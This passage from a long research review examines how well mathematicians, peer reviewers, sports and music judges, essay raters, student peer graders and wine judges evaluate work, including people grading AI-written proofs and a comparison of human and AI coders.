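These mathematicians were also sometimes unable to reach a verdict. One of the harder arguments was a valid proof from the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Four of the eight accepted it, and the other four couldn't decide whether one of its steps was justified. No one spent more than twenty minutes on any argument, so the undecided four might have reached a verdict with more time.

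Several mathematicians said that their checking depends on the author. Four were more likely to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it. One admitted that he generally doesn't read the proofs in journal papers if he is convinced the result is true. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, also found that mathematicians sometimes rely on the authority of others who have read a proof. Relying on others only works if somebody has checked the proof.

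### When experts disagree about a proof

Selden and Selden thought mathematicians agree remarkably well about whether an argument is a proof, but they hadn't tested this. Five of the 12 mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study rejected the argument that Selden and Selden presented as sound. One of the five complained that the writer had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order or explained what they were doing.

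The argument that skips the crucial step caused more trouble. Its reasoning is, in effect, that n × n is a multiple of 3, so n must be too. This is true because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the numbers in it. The same reasoning fails for 4, which divides 6 × 6 = 36 but doesn't divide 6.

All eight of Weber's mathematicians knew the missing rule and could have filled the gap, but they disagreed about whether the student was allowed to leave it out. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it and one couldn't decide without knowing what the course had covered. One who rejected it reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class had already learned the rule. In Inglis and Alcock's study, students rejected this argument more often than mathematicians. That may be chance, but readers who can complete an argument may also be more willing to overlook a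 gap in it.

The calculus argument was about the integral of 1/x, which is the natural logarithm of x. The usual formula for integrating a power of x fails here because it requires dividing by zero. The writer avoided this by taking powers closer and closer to −1, and showed that the formula then approaches the logarithm. The answer is correct, but one mathematician objected that the writer hadn't said how they defined e and the logarithm. Depending on the definitions, the proof might use facts that depend on the result.

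People who accept such an argument may have missed a problem, or they may have seen it and thought it didn't matter. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge an argument from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, with applied mathematicians more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when shown a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. They therefore seem to have had different standards for what a proof must include, rather than to have overlooked the problem.

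Mathematicians do agree about some arguments. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but strongly agreed that the conventional proofs were valid. A counterexample is more conclusive than a complaint about missing detail, and all 12 of Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians also rejected the argument about primes.

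### People grading proofs by AI

People now also check proofs written by AI models. For the Open Proof Corpus, published by Dekoninck and colleagues in 2025, people with experience in mathematical olympiads judged more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. First Proof, organized by leading mathematicians, uses problems from mathematical research. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch basically right.

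These projects reveal more about the models than about human judgement. The olympiad graders could probably have solved many of the problems they marked, and the mathematicians who set the first batch of First Proof problems had already proved the results. To find out whether people can check proofs they couldn't have written, researchers would have to give the same proofs to weaker mathematicians and compare their verdicts with the experts'.

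### Errors planted in medical papers

Scientific journals ask researchers to review papers before publication. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues tested the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with a paper describing an invented trial of a migraine drug. They had planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. The journal received recommendations on the paper from 199 reviewers.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
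|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

On average, reviewers found about a third of the major errors. Two-thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. But a reviewer can reach the right verdict without finding every error, and most did recommend rejection. Some may also have stopped listing problems once they found a fatal one, so they may have noticed more than they reported.

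Editors usually ask more than one reviewer. If every reviewer had a 34 per cent chance of finding each major error, independently of the others, three reviewers would find 71 per cent of them. They will find fewer if some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of finding any error in one half of the set, but only an 8 per cent chance for any error in the other half. The average is still 34 per cent, but three reviewers would find only 58 per cent, and most of the errors they missed would be the hard ones.

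Fiona Godlee and colleagues ran a similar test at the *BMJ* that year. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two on average, and 16 per cent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found. If anonymity had made reviewers careless, signing should have made them more careful.

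Sara Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They randomly divided about 600 *BMJ* reviewers into three groups. One attended a workshop, another worked through a training package at home, and the third received no training. Over several months, the researchers sent each reviewer three papers, each containing nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, before any training. In the second, the trained groups found about 3.0 and 3.1, compared with 2.1 in the untrained group. Six months later, this advantage had disappeared.

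Training therefore temporarily helped reviewers find about one more error out of nine. It didn't change how long they spent on a paper, so they apparently used the time better. In a further analysis published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, in which researchers influence which patients receive which treatment. More than 60 per cent of those who rejected a paper mentioned it. Reviewers were worse at noticing problems with how a study fitted into earlier research. Noticing these problems requires knowing about work that the paper may not mention.

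Most reviewers have published papers of their own, so being able to produce research doesn't guarantee that someone will find the flaws in it. But these reviewers may not all be able to produce *sound* research. Someone who doesn't see that a conclusion goes beyond the results may also write such conclusions, as the dual-burden account would predict.

The reviewers may also have missed errors because they were busy. Reviewers usually work without pay, and an editor who receives a short report can't tell whether the reviewer found nothing wrong or stopped looking after half an hour. Researchers could separate these explanations by pointing reviewers to the faulty passage and asking what is wrong with it. A reviewer who can answer had the necessary knowledge but didn't look closely enough or didn't think to apply it. A reviewer who still sees no problem would probably have missed it no matter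 how much time they had.

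## Judges of sport, dance and music who can and cannot perform

Most reviewers of medical papers also write them, but many people watch sport and the performing arts for years without taking part. Researchers can compare these spectators with performers to find out whether taking part improves judgement beyond what people learn by watching.

### Predicting free throws

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed short films of free throws to ten professional players, ten "expert watchers" and ten students who had never played. The watchers were five coaches and five sports journalists, who spent about as many hours a week watching basketball as the players spent training. One professional took all the throws, and half went in. Each film stopped at one of ten points, some before the ball left his hand and some while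 it was in the air. Participants then answered "in", "out" or "I don't know".

| Group | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% |

The players could apparently judge the throw from the shooter's body. They were right more often than they were unsure once they had seen 0.57 seconds of film, about a fifth of a second before the ball left his hand. Novices reached that point only as he released the ball.

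The coaches and journalists had an average of 17 years' experience with basketball but did no better than the novices. If each "I don't know" counts as half right, the average result of a coin toss, the players score 81 per cent, the coaches and journalists 63 and the novices 65. Aglioti and colleagues conclude that watching without playing is not enough to achieve excellence.

This doesn't refute Kruger and Dunning's claim that coaches can understand a sport they can't play well. A player going for a rebound has to guess early where the ball will go, but a coach rarely has to. A coach who can't predict where an individual throw will go may still notice over a week of practice that a player straightens his knees too soon.

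The comparison between playing and watching also has weaknesses. Aglioti and colleagues describe the watchers as having no direct experience of playing, but the coaches among them had played until about nine years earlier, on average. The watchers were nine years older than the players. Each participant also saw the same twelve throws ten times, cut off at different points and shown in random order, so anyone who recognized a throw from a longer clip could have remembered how it ended.

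Later experiments found limits to players' advantage. *The effects of sport expertise and shot results* reports that experienced players in a study by Uchida and Mizuguchi predicted free throws better than chance. But according to *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction*, some studies found an advantage only for throws that went in, and in one study players did worse than novices at predicting their own misses. A bias towards answering "in" would produce this pattern, because someone who always says "in" is right about every throw that goes in and wrong about every miss. Such a bias can't explain Aglioti's result, since half of those throws missed and the players were wrong only 4 per cent of the time.

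### What doing might add to watching

Aglioti and colleagues think people perceive a movement partly through their own ability to make it. On this account, a player watching a free throw mentally runs through the same movement and senses when something is wrong. The alternative explanation is that players have watched free throws more closely. They see teammates' throws from a few metres away and learn the result immediately, while a journalist may be following the whole game.

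In a second experiment, the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls movement and measured how strongly muscles in the hand and forearm responded. Both players and watchers responded more strongly to basketball throws than to football kicks. But only the players' responses differed between successful throws and misses. The difference appeared in a muscle that moves the little finger, as the ball left the shooter's hand. At that moment, the angle of his little finger was the only measured joint angle that differed between successful throws and misses.

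This precise match fits the idea that players use their own motor system to judge the throw, but doesn't prove it, because a player might first see that the throw is bad and then respond to it. Other brain studies are consistent with both explanations. Aglioti and colleagues cite research in which people showed more activity in movement areas when they watched dance moves they had performed, after controlling for how familiar the moves looked. But *Anticipation of wheelchair and rollerblade actions in spinal cord injured people* describes a study by Abreu, Macaluso and colleagues (2012) in which expert basketball players also showed more activity in areas that help people perceive bodies. Players may therefore be better at both perceiving the movement and simulating it.

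Teaching people a movement they can't see helps separate the effect of doing it from the effect of watching it. In *Nonvisual motor training influences biological motion perception*, Casile and Giese (2006) trained blindfolded people to walk with a new rhythm. Before and after the training, participants tried to recognize walking patterns from moving points of light. They improved only on the pattern they had learned to perform, and those who performed it most accurately recognized it best afterwards.

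Casile and Giese's participants learned the movement without seeing it, so closer watching can't explain why they got better at recognizing it. But *How doing affects seeing* (2006) reports Casile and Giese's suggestion that participants may have imagined what the movement looked like while practising it. Participants also had to recognize a movement, not judge how well someone performed it. Evidence on people who move *while* watching is less consistent. Christensen, Ilg and Giese (2011) note that perception improved in some earlier studies and worsened in others.

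### Gymnastics judges

Some gymnastics judges can perform the skills they score. In 2012 Alexandra Pizzera showed 58 judges videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill judged it better than those who couldn't. This is a correlation, and judges who can perform a difficult skill have probably also spent more time around gymnasts, which could explain the difference.

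*Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (Pizzera, Möller and Plessner, 2018) did not find this advantage in a later test, in which 35 judges scored 21 gymnasts on the vault while the researchers recorded where the judges looked. Those who could perform the skill judged no better than those who couldn't, but judges with a higher licence did better than judges with a lower one. The higher-licensed judges looked at the gymnast more often, particularly at the head and arms.

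Judges who could perform the vault looked at the gymnast much as the higher-licensed judges did, though they paid more attention to the feet. So people may learn where to look by performing a skill without becoming more accurate at scoring it. But with only 35 judges, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage, and experience that helps in judging the beam may not help in judging the vault. Together, the two studies suggest that people can learn to judge a skill well without being able to perform it, but they leave open whether being able to perform it helps further.

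### When experts judge beginners

Skill may even make people worse judges of some performances. *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers* (Larson and Billeter, 2017) found that expertise improved people's judgement of high-level dance competitions but worsened their judgement of low-level ones.

They explain this with adaptation level theory, which holds that people perceive things relative to what they are used to and notice differences best near that level. Someone who has always lived in the tropics may easily tell 30 degrees from 33, but find both 3 and 6 degrees cold. In the same way, an expert dancer is used to nearly ideal dancing, so two beginners may both fall so far short of it that they look equally bad to the expert, even if one is clearly better.

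The same reasoning should apply in reverse to beginners, who are used to beginners' dancing and may find two national finalists equally brilliant. If this is right, people judge best when the work is close to the level they know, and get worse the further it is above or below that level. The best judge for a school dance contest might then be someone who dances fairly well, while a national final would need an expert. Whether a study finds that skill helps, hurts or makes no difference could also depend on the level of the work being judged.

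Marking scales can add to the problem. An expert who marks beginners out of ten by professional standards may give nearly all of them a 1 or a 2, which leaves little room to show who is better. Ranking the beginners would avoid this, but it wouldn't help if the expert can't see the difference between them.

Evidence from hip hop gives more support to the idea that performers judge better. In a competition studied by Carrillo, Marsh-Rollo and Trainor (2025), five paid judges and members of the audience scored the groups. Both gave higher scores to groups that moved in better synchrony, but audience members who had trained in hip hop were more likely than the others to predict the winner. Because the judges decided who won, the trained dancers may have seen more in the routines or just known better what hip hop judges like. The judges agreed closely (a reliability of 0.94), which suggests they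 shared a standard that dancers could have learned.

### Hearing wrong notes

Researchers can assess singing without a jury by measuring the pitch of each note. In most Western popular music, each note's frequency is about 1.06 times that of the note a semitone below, so the next note above 440 vibrations per second is at about 466. A singer who lands on 453 is between the two and sounds out of tune.

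Many listeners who couldn't do this calculation can still hear the mistake. In *Layman versus Professional Musician*, Larrouy-Maestri, Magis and colleagues (2015) had people without musical training judge melodies sung by untrained singers. *The mistuning perception test* cites their study as evidence that lay listeners judge pitch accuracy reliably, and explains that people learn the rules of their culture's music by hearing it. Similarly, receptive bilinguals learn to notice grammatical mistakes in a language they barely speak.

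Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues note that laypeople are much worse at judging their own singing and perceive pitch less well than music experts. Someone who wrongly thinks they sing in tune may still hear when somebody else doesn't. The result shows that people need no formal training to hear wrong notes, though most people without training have sung at least a little. Singing in tune is also only one part of singing well, so the result doesn't show that untrained listeners could choose between two professionals who both sing in tune.

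### Choosing the winner without hearing the music

In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance*, Tsay (2013) gave people six-second clips of the top three finalists in each of ten classical music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Some participants only heard the music, some watched silent video, and some got both. Most people believed that sound mattered most, but both novices and professional musicians did best with silent video.

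Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with different clips and listeners. *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018) first used nine of Tsay's ten competitions, then new clips. *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators' musical experience and auditory-visual integration* (Samma, Honda and Fujii, 2025) used Japanese brass band competitions. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) used longer clips from violin competitions. The table shows how often participants picked the winner and how often they would have by guessing.

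| Study and participants | Guessing | Sound only | Silent video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, 185 novices | 33% | 29% | 46% | 35% |
| Tsay, 103 professional musicians | 33% | 26% | 47% | 30% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33% | 30% | 39% | 36% |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips of winner and runner-up | 50% | 45% | 51% | 43% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and someone who went out earlier | 50% | 68% | 45% | 64% |
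| Samma and colleagues, brass band players | 33% | 39% | 37% | 37% |
| Samma and colleagues, other musicians | 33% | 29% | 50% | 32% |
| Samma and colleagues, non-musicians | 33% | 36% | 43% | 38% |
| Vogt and colleagues, mixed group | 33% | 35% | 51% | 38% |

Mehr and colleagues confirmed Tsay's finding using her clips, though the advantage of silent video was smaller. When they compared winners with much weaker musicians, that advantage disappeared, and participants could pick the winner from sound but not from silent video. This suggests that people can hear large differences in quality, and that silent video helps mainly when the musicians are about equally good.

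But in the second experiment of their replication, Mehr and colleagues changed both the clips and the number of performers, so they couldn't tell which change mattered. The third experiment used only five pairs. Vogt and colleagues report that Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the second experiment and found that people still did better with silent video than with sound, though no better than chance.

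Studies of musical groups have had equally mixed results. Tsay later paired top orchestras with regional or university ones, where the difference should have been easy to hear. People picked the top orchestra 64 per cent of the time from silent video and only 53 per cent from sound. Novices had also picked the winners among smaller ensembles from silent video more often than chance, but *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* describes a failed replication in which 96 novices chose correctly 35 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

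It is also unclear what a correct answer means. The juries had both seen and heard the musicians, and Tsay told WGBH's *How to win that music competition* (2013) that they had "heavily overweighted visual information at the expense of sound". If so, people watching silent video may have predicted the juries' mistakes. But she also said that passion and creativity are part of a high-quality performance and are easier to see than to hear. When she asked people watching silent video to choose the most passionate performer, they chose the winner 60 per cent of the time, more often than people trying to pick the winner. Whether the juries were wrong depends on whether a music competition should reward visible passion, which can't be determined from the data. An article in The Conversation argues that people may still judge most music by its sound and rely on looks only when the choice is hard.

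Being able to play an instrument may help people judge performances on it. Tsay's professional musicians did no better than novices, but many of them were probably judging instruments they didn't play. Samma and colleagues found that brass band players picked the winning band by ear 39 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for other musicians with about as many years of training. In the study by Vogt and colleagues, experience with the violin or viola predicted how well people did with sound alone, but not with video.

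As with the blindfolded walkers, people judged better when they had experience of the particular thing they were judging. The advantage was small. Brass band players got about four competitions in ten right, when guessing would have got more than three. They had also heard more brass bands than the other musicians had, and most had entered such competitions, so they may have learned to judge by playing, by listening or by finding out who won.

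## How well trained raters and fellow students grade essays and coursework

Unlike brass band players, who can find out who won a competition, people who grade essays can only compare their grades with other people's. These comparisons show that even people who write well often disagree about how good an essay is.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 distinguished readers grade the same 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. They could choose from nine grades. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 per cent received at least seven.

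These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, a few unusual graders are enough to spread the grades across the whole scale. Even if any two readers' grades had correlated at 0.8, a typical paper would have received about five different grades. But the median correlation between readers was only 0.31, which is low. The average of all 53 grades would still have a reliability of about 0.96 by the Spearman-Brown formula, but no school can have 53 people read every essay.

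Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in grades was random or came from individual readers' preferences. They also found a substantial core of agreement about the papers' general merit. The readers fell into five "schools of thought", with some caring most about ideas, for example, and others about grammar and punctuation. Two such readers may both judge well by their own standards, so a low correlation between their grades doesn't mean that either was careless.

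Readers in each profession agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. English teachers may have a better idea of good writing. Or they may just have graded more consistently because they grade essays regularly, and less random error in their grades would raise their correlations with other readers.

Diederich and colleagues deliberately left readers to grade by their own standards, so the low agreement doesn't show how closely readers can agree. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found considerable agreement among 20 readers of 38 English essays. Torgerson and Green also saw weak signs of separate schools of thought among the readers, but thought these might be due to chance.

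### Severity, inconsistency and the halo effect

Researchers who study raters distinguish several kinds of error:

- Severity: Finn gives every essay two marks fewer than other raters do.
- Inconsistency: Gita gives an essay 5 on Monday and 8 on Friday.
- The halo effect: Hugo admires an essay's elegant style, so he also gives it a high mark for its evidence, which is thin.

Suppose one rater, Finn, grades every essay two marks too low, while another, Gita, grades some too high and others too low. If Finn graded all the essays, his severity wouldn't change their ranking. But when several raters divide up the essays, a student graded by Finn may fail while another with an equally good essay passes. Anyone who knows how severe Finn is can correct this by adding two marks to his grades. Gita's grades are harder to correct because nobody can tell which are too high and which are too low. The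 main remedy is to average them with other raters' grades.

The halo effect is difficult to detect because essays with an elegant style often have good evidence too. Trainers used to warn raters against giving similar marks for different qualities or giving too many high marks. In 1980 Bernardin and Pence found that this kind of training didn't make ratings more accurate and sometimes made them less so. The raters had apparently learned to avoid patterns of marks that looked suspicious, even when the marks were accurate.

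A rater's own handwriting can also influence the grades they give. Huck and Bounds reported in 1972 that raters with neat handwriting gave higher grades to neat essays than to messy ones, while raters with messy handwriting graded both alike. If handwriting shouldn't count, the raters with messy handwriting were the better judges in this study, even though they were worse at producing neat work.

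### What training changes

Training usually teaches essay raters a common standard. Trainees study scoring rules that describe, for instance, how an essay that scores 4 for organization differs from one that scores 6. They then read sample essays that experienced raters have graded, and grade practice essays themselves. A trainer shows them where their grades were off and explains why.

In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) studied 16 raters of an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before training, the eight inexperienced raters tended to be more severe and less consistent than the eight experienced ones. After training, the two groups were more alike and most raters were more consistent, but raters still differed significantly in severity. All 16 took the training, so practice alone may explain part of the improvement.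 Cushing Weigle (1994) had earlier found that training also helped raters understand the scoring criteria.

In 1995, Tom Lumley and Tim McNamara advised against reporting raters' raw scores on an English speaking test for health professionals, because the raters still differed so much in severity after training. Eckes, who studies language testing, cites research in which such differences lasted for three years. Training still seems to have some lasting value, since Lumley (2002) lists it among the measures that have made writing assessment more reliable over the years.

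Cushing Weigle's raters became more consistent, meaning that each rater's grades became more predictable, but their agreement with one another improved less. Neither improvement shows that their grades became more accurate, because a rater can predictably reward the wrong things.

Research on workplace raters comes closer to measuring accuracy. Participants typically rate recordings of people at work, and researchers compare their ratings with those of experts who have studied the recordings carefully. In frame-of-reference training, participants learn what good and bad performance look like on each scale, practise rating, and hear how their ratings differ from the experts'. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Woehr and Huffcutt found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average, which would make the typical trained rater more accurate than about 80 per cent of untrained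 ones. Roch and colleagues updated the analysis in 2012 and found a smaller gain of 0.50, which would lower that figure to about 69 per cent.

These are substantial gains from a short course, and participants don't have to learn the job they are rating. But the trainers teach the same standard that the experts applied, so the results show that people can quickly learn to judge as the experts do, but not whether the experts are right.

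Training can make raters agree more while making their grades less accurate. Suppose an essay's quality depends equally on its ideas and its organization, which are unrelated. One rater grades only the ideas and another only the organization, both perfectly. Their grades don't correlate, but the average of the two measures quality perfectly. If training persuades both raters to grade only ideas, they will agree perfectly, but the correlation between their average grade and quality will fall from 1 to 0.71.

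### Choosing the better of two pieces

Comparative judgement deals with severity in a different way. Raters see two essays at a time and say which is better, so a harsh rater and a generous one can give the same answer. After many raters have compared many pairs, a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each essay, much as chess ratings summarize the results of games. The usual model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, has the same form as the chess formula. If a and b are the scores of essays A and B, then

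probability that a rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Suppose raters prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, and the model multiplies them to get odds of 9 to 1 for A against C. It therefore predicts that raters will prefer A to C nine times out of ten, even if nobody has compared the two.

In 2019 Verhavert and colleagues combined the results of 49 assessments of this kind and found that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. With 100 essays and 30 comparisons per essay, raters would have to make 1,500 choices, since each choice compares two essays. High reliability therefore comes partly from the large number of judgements, and doesn't prove that any single rater judges well.

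People don't have to be experts for the method to work. In 2014 Ian Jones and Lara Alcock had 194 first-year mathematics students take a written calculus test and then compare one another's answers in pairs, without any marking criteria. Jones and Alcock randomly split the students into two groups, whose rankings agreed well with each other and with a ranking by experts. These students had studied the subject and taken the test themselves, and complete novices may do less well. In Verhavert and colleagues' analysis, both experts and fellow students were more likely than novices to reach the point where further comparisons added little reliability.

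Like averaging, comparing essays in pairs doesn't remove preferences that raters share, such as a liking for long essays.

### Students grading one another

Students who grade their classmates' work are, on average, as good at producing it as the classmates they grade. If they grade about as well as their instructor, judging coursework doesn't require much more skill than students already have.

In 2000, Falchikov and Goldfinch combined 48 studies of peer assessment and found an average correlation of 0.69 between students' and teachers' marks. Students agreed more closely with teachers when they gave a single overall mark based on criteria they understood well than when they marked several qualities separately. They also agreed more closely about academic work than about professional practice, such as how a trainee treats a patient. Falchikov and Goldfinch found no evidence that students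 in advanced courses agreed with teachers more closely than beginners did.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Peer assessment in the digital age*, combined later studies and found an average correlation of 0.63. In their data, graduate students did agree better with teachers than undergraduates and school pupils. Correlations were also higher when:

- students took part voluntarily
- students could see whose work they were grading, or who was grading theirs
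- graders wrote comments as well as giving marks
- graders helped to develop the criteria
- the work was by one student and not by a group

They were lower for medical and clinical subjects and for assessments on computers. These are differences between studies, so they may have other causes. For example, voluntary assessment may attract more careful students.

Results also vary between courses that use the same method. Cho, Schunn and Wilson (2006), in *Validity and Reliability of Scaffolded Peer Assessment of Writing*, studied 708 students in 16 courses. All had guidance, detailed scoring rules and incentives to grade carefully, but the reliability of their grades ranged from 0.45 to 0.88 across courses.

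A correlation also doesn't show whether students grade too generously. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) compared students' grades with staff grades in an online design course. The second time the course ran, 65.5 per cent of the students' grades were within 10 per cent of the staff grade. That is close enough for useful feedback, but about a third of the students got a grade that was further off. Students also graded work from their own country 3.6 per cent higher than work from elsewhere, and graded their own work 7 per cent higher than the staff did.

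### Whether better students are better graders

When Kruger and Dunning had students grade grammar tests, the weakest students' total error was nearly twice that of the strongest. Larger studies of real coursework have found a much smaller difference.

*Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) analysed 63,199 grades from the same online design course. Each student had to grade a training example correctly before grading five other pieces of work. One of the five was a piece that about 160 students graded, and Piech and colleagues took the average of those grades as the piece's true grade.

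Students who did better work were somewhat more reliable graders, although the very best students were less accurate than those who were merely good. When the researchers combined four students' grades, correcting for each student's severity or generosity but giving every grader equal weight, the typical error was 5.42 points out of 100. A method that also gave more weight to graders whose own work was better reduced the error only to 5.30, or by about 2 per cent.

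Correcting for how severe or generous each student was accounted for about 95 per cent of the improvement over the course's original method, which took the median of the four grades. Students' severity was moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.33 from one assignment to the next. The precision of their grading was hardly stable, perhaps because four or five grades are too few to measure it.

De Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2016), in *Dynamics of Peer Grading*, found an equally weak link between students' ability and the accuracy of their grading in ordinary high-school and university classes. They analysed 113,169 reviews from 288 assignments, mostly in computer science. They measured each student's ability by the grade classmates gave the student's own work, and each grading error by the distance from the class's consensus, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest grades for a piece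 of work. Students whose work was in the bottom 30 per cent made errors about 15 per cent larger than the average of 6.2 points out of 100, a difference of roughly one point.

De Alfaro and Shavlovsky suggest that the difference was small because instructors gave clear grading instructions, students in the same class have similar abilities, and grading homework is usually easier than doing it. The argument from search predicts the third reason. In many of the computer science assignments, for example, a student could run a classmate's program to see whether it worked. Students also had a reason to grade carefully, because the accuracy of their grading normally counted for 15 per cent of their own mark. They could also decline to grade some work they didn't understand.

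The true difference may be larger than 15 per cent, because a grade from a few classmates on one assignment is a rough measure of ability. As with the grammar tests, a small error doesn't prove good judgement, because a student can keep their errors small by giving everyone an average grade.

Large errors were often due to the work rather than the grader. When one student badly misjudged a piece that an instructor had also graded, other students were likely to misjudge it too. This tendency was about five times as strong as the tendency for one student to make several large errors. Replacing the weakest graders would therefore prevent only some of the worst mistakes.

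Piech and colleagues found that students were least biased when they graded work of about the same standard as their own. The best students gave the worst work grades that were much too low, and the weakest students gave the best work grades that were too high. The weakest students didn't mistake the best work for poor work, but weaker students were more generous in general, so their high grades don't show that they could tell very good work from excellent work.

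The study with the best standard of comparison is Xiong and Schunn's (2021) *Reviewer, essay, and reviewing-process characteristics that predict errors in web-based peer review*, which compared the grades pupils gave essays with experts' grades in an advanced English course at ten high schools. The grader's ability helped predict grades that were too low, but not grades that were too high. In Patton and Dunning's study of scientific headlines, by contrast, knowing more mainly helped people reject false statements. If the same were true of essays, ability should have affected how often pupils overrated weak ones.

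### When the instructor's grade may be wrong

Most studies of peer assessment treat the instructor's grade as correct, but another instructor might have given a different one. Suppose any two graders' marks correlate at 0.5, whether the graders are students or instructors. The average of four students' marks will then correlate with one instructor's marks at 0.63, the average correlation that Li and colleagues found. Each student in this example grades as well as the instructor, but a researcher who treats the instructor as infallible will conclude that the students make many mistakes. Poor student graders and an excellent instructor could also produce a correlation of 0.63, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which is true.

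De Alfaro and Shavlovsky's data show how much the choice of standard matters. The table gives the average difference between a student's grade and each standard, in points out of 100.

| Subject | Distance from instructor's grade | Distance from students' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Physics | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Business | 16.5 | 7.7 |
| English | 17.2 | 8.4 |

A student's own grade can influence the consensus, which makes the distance between them somewhat smaller. Outside computer science, the instructors' grades come from only one or two assignments per subject. Still, the business and English students' grades were about twice as far from their instructor's as from one another's. The students may have shared a mistaken idea of what makes an essay good, or the instructors may have had unusual tastes.

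An instructor's tastes can also create a false link between ability and judgement. If an instructor overvalues long essays, a student who shares this taste will write long essays and get high marks for them, and will also give high marks to classmates' long essays, as the instructor does. The student will then look like both a good writer and a good judge, even if they are neither. Using the students' consensus as the standard has the same problem if most of the class likes long essays.

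Xiong and Schunn argue that researchers need several experts to grade each piece of work. This reduces random error and the influence of any one expert's tastes, but experts can still agree on a mistake. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a different task in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Three trained people and five AI language models labelled messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. They chose from 72 labels, such as "unit planning", and usually gave each message one or two.

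Liu and colleagues measured agreement between two coders by dividing the number of labels both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Agreement averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. They then showed an education researcher pairs of label sets for the same message, without saying who had produced them, and asked which was better. The expert had a clear preference in 515 comparisons between a person and a model, and chose the person's labels in 51.5 per cent of them. The expert therefore judged people and models about equally good, whereas researchers would normally conclude from the lower agreement that the models were worse. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored slightly higher than the best human coder, but under the Bradley-Terry formula that gap corresponds to only a 52 per cent chance of winning a comparison.

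The human coders had agreed fairly well about when to use the label for English language skills. But when a model and a person disagreed about whether it applied, the expert endorsed the label 61 per cent of the time if the model had chosen it and 30 per cent if the person had. Liu and colleagues think the human coders shared a habit of using some labels too rarely, which they may have picked up while discussing their decisions in training. The models overused some labels that depend on a teacher's unstated intentions, such as the one for adapting lessons to different ability levels. The expert endorsed that label 27 per cent of the time when a model had chosen it and 86 per cent when a person had.

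The results for individual labels typically come from fewer than 20 comparisons. They also depend on one expert's judgment, and Liu and colleagues concede that another expert might have agreed with the human coders. If two such experts agreed no better than two of Diederich's readers, a second expert could easily have changed the results for many labels.

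## How consistent wine judges and art authenticators are

Comparing two experts' verdicts shows whether they agree, but not whether either would give the same verdict twice. Consistency is easier to test with wine than with essays, because readers remember essays, while a judge who tastes dozens of glasses in a morning is unlikely to recognize a repeat. Many wine judges and art authenticators have spent years judging things they don't make, so studying them can show how much skill people gain from practice at judging alone.

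### The same wine three times

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who also made wine, tested 65 to 70 judges a year at a major American wine competition from 2005 to 2008 (Hodgson, 2008, *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*). Each panel of four judges received 30 glasses, three of them poured from the same bottle. About 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for those three glasses within one medal group, such as silver. Another 10 per cent sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold.

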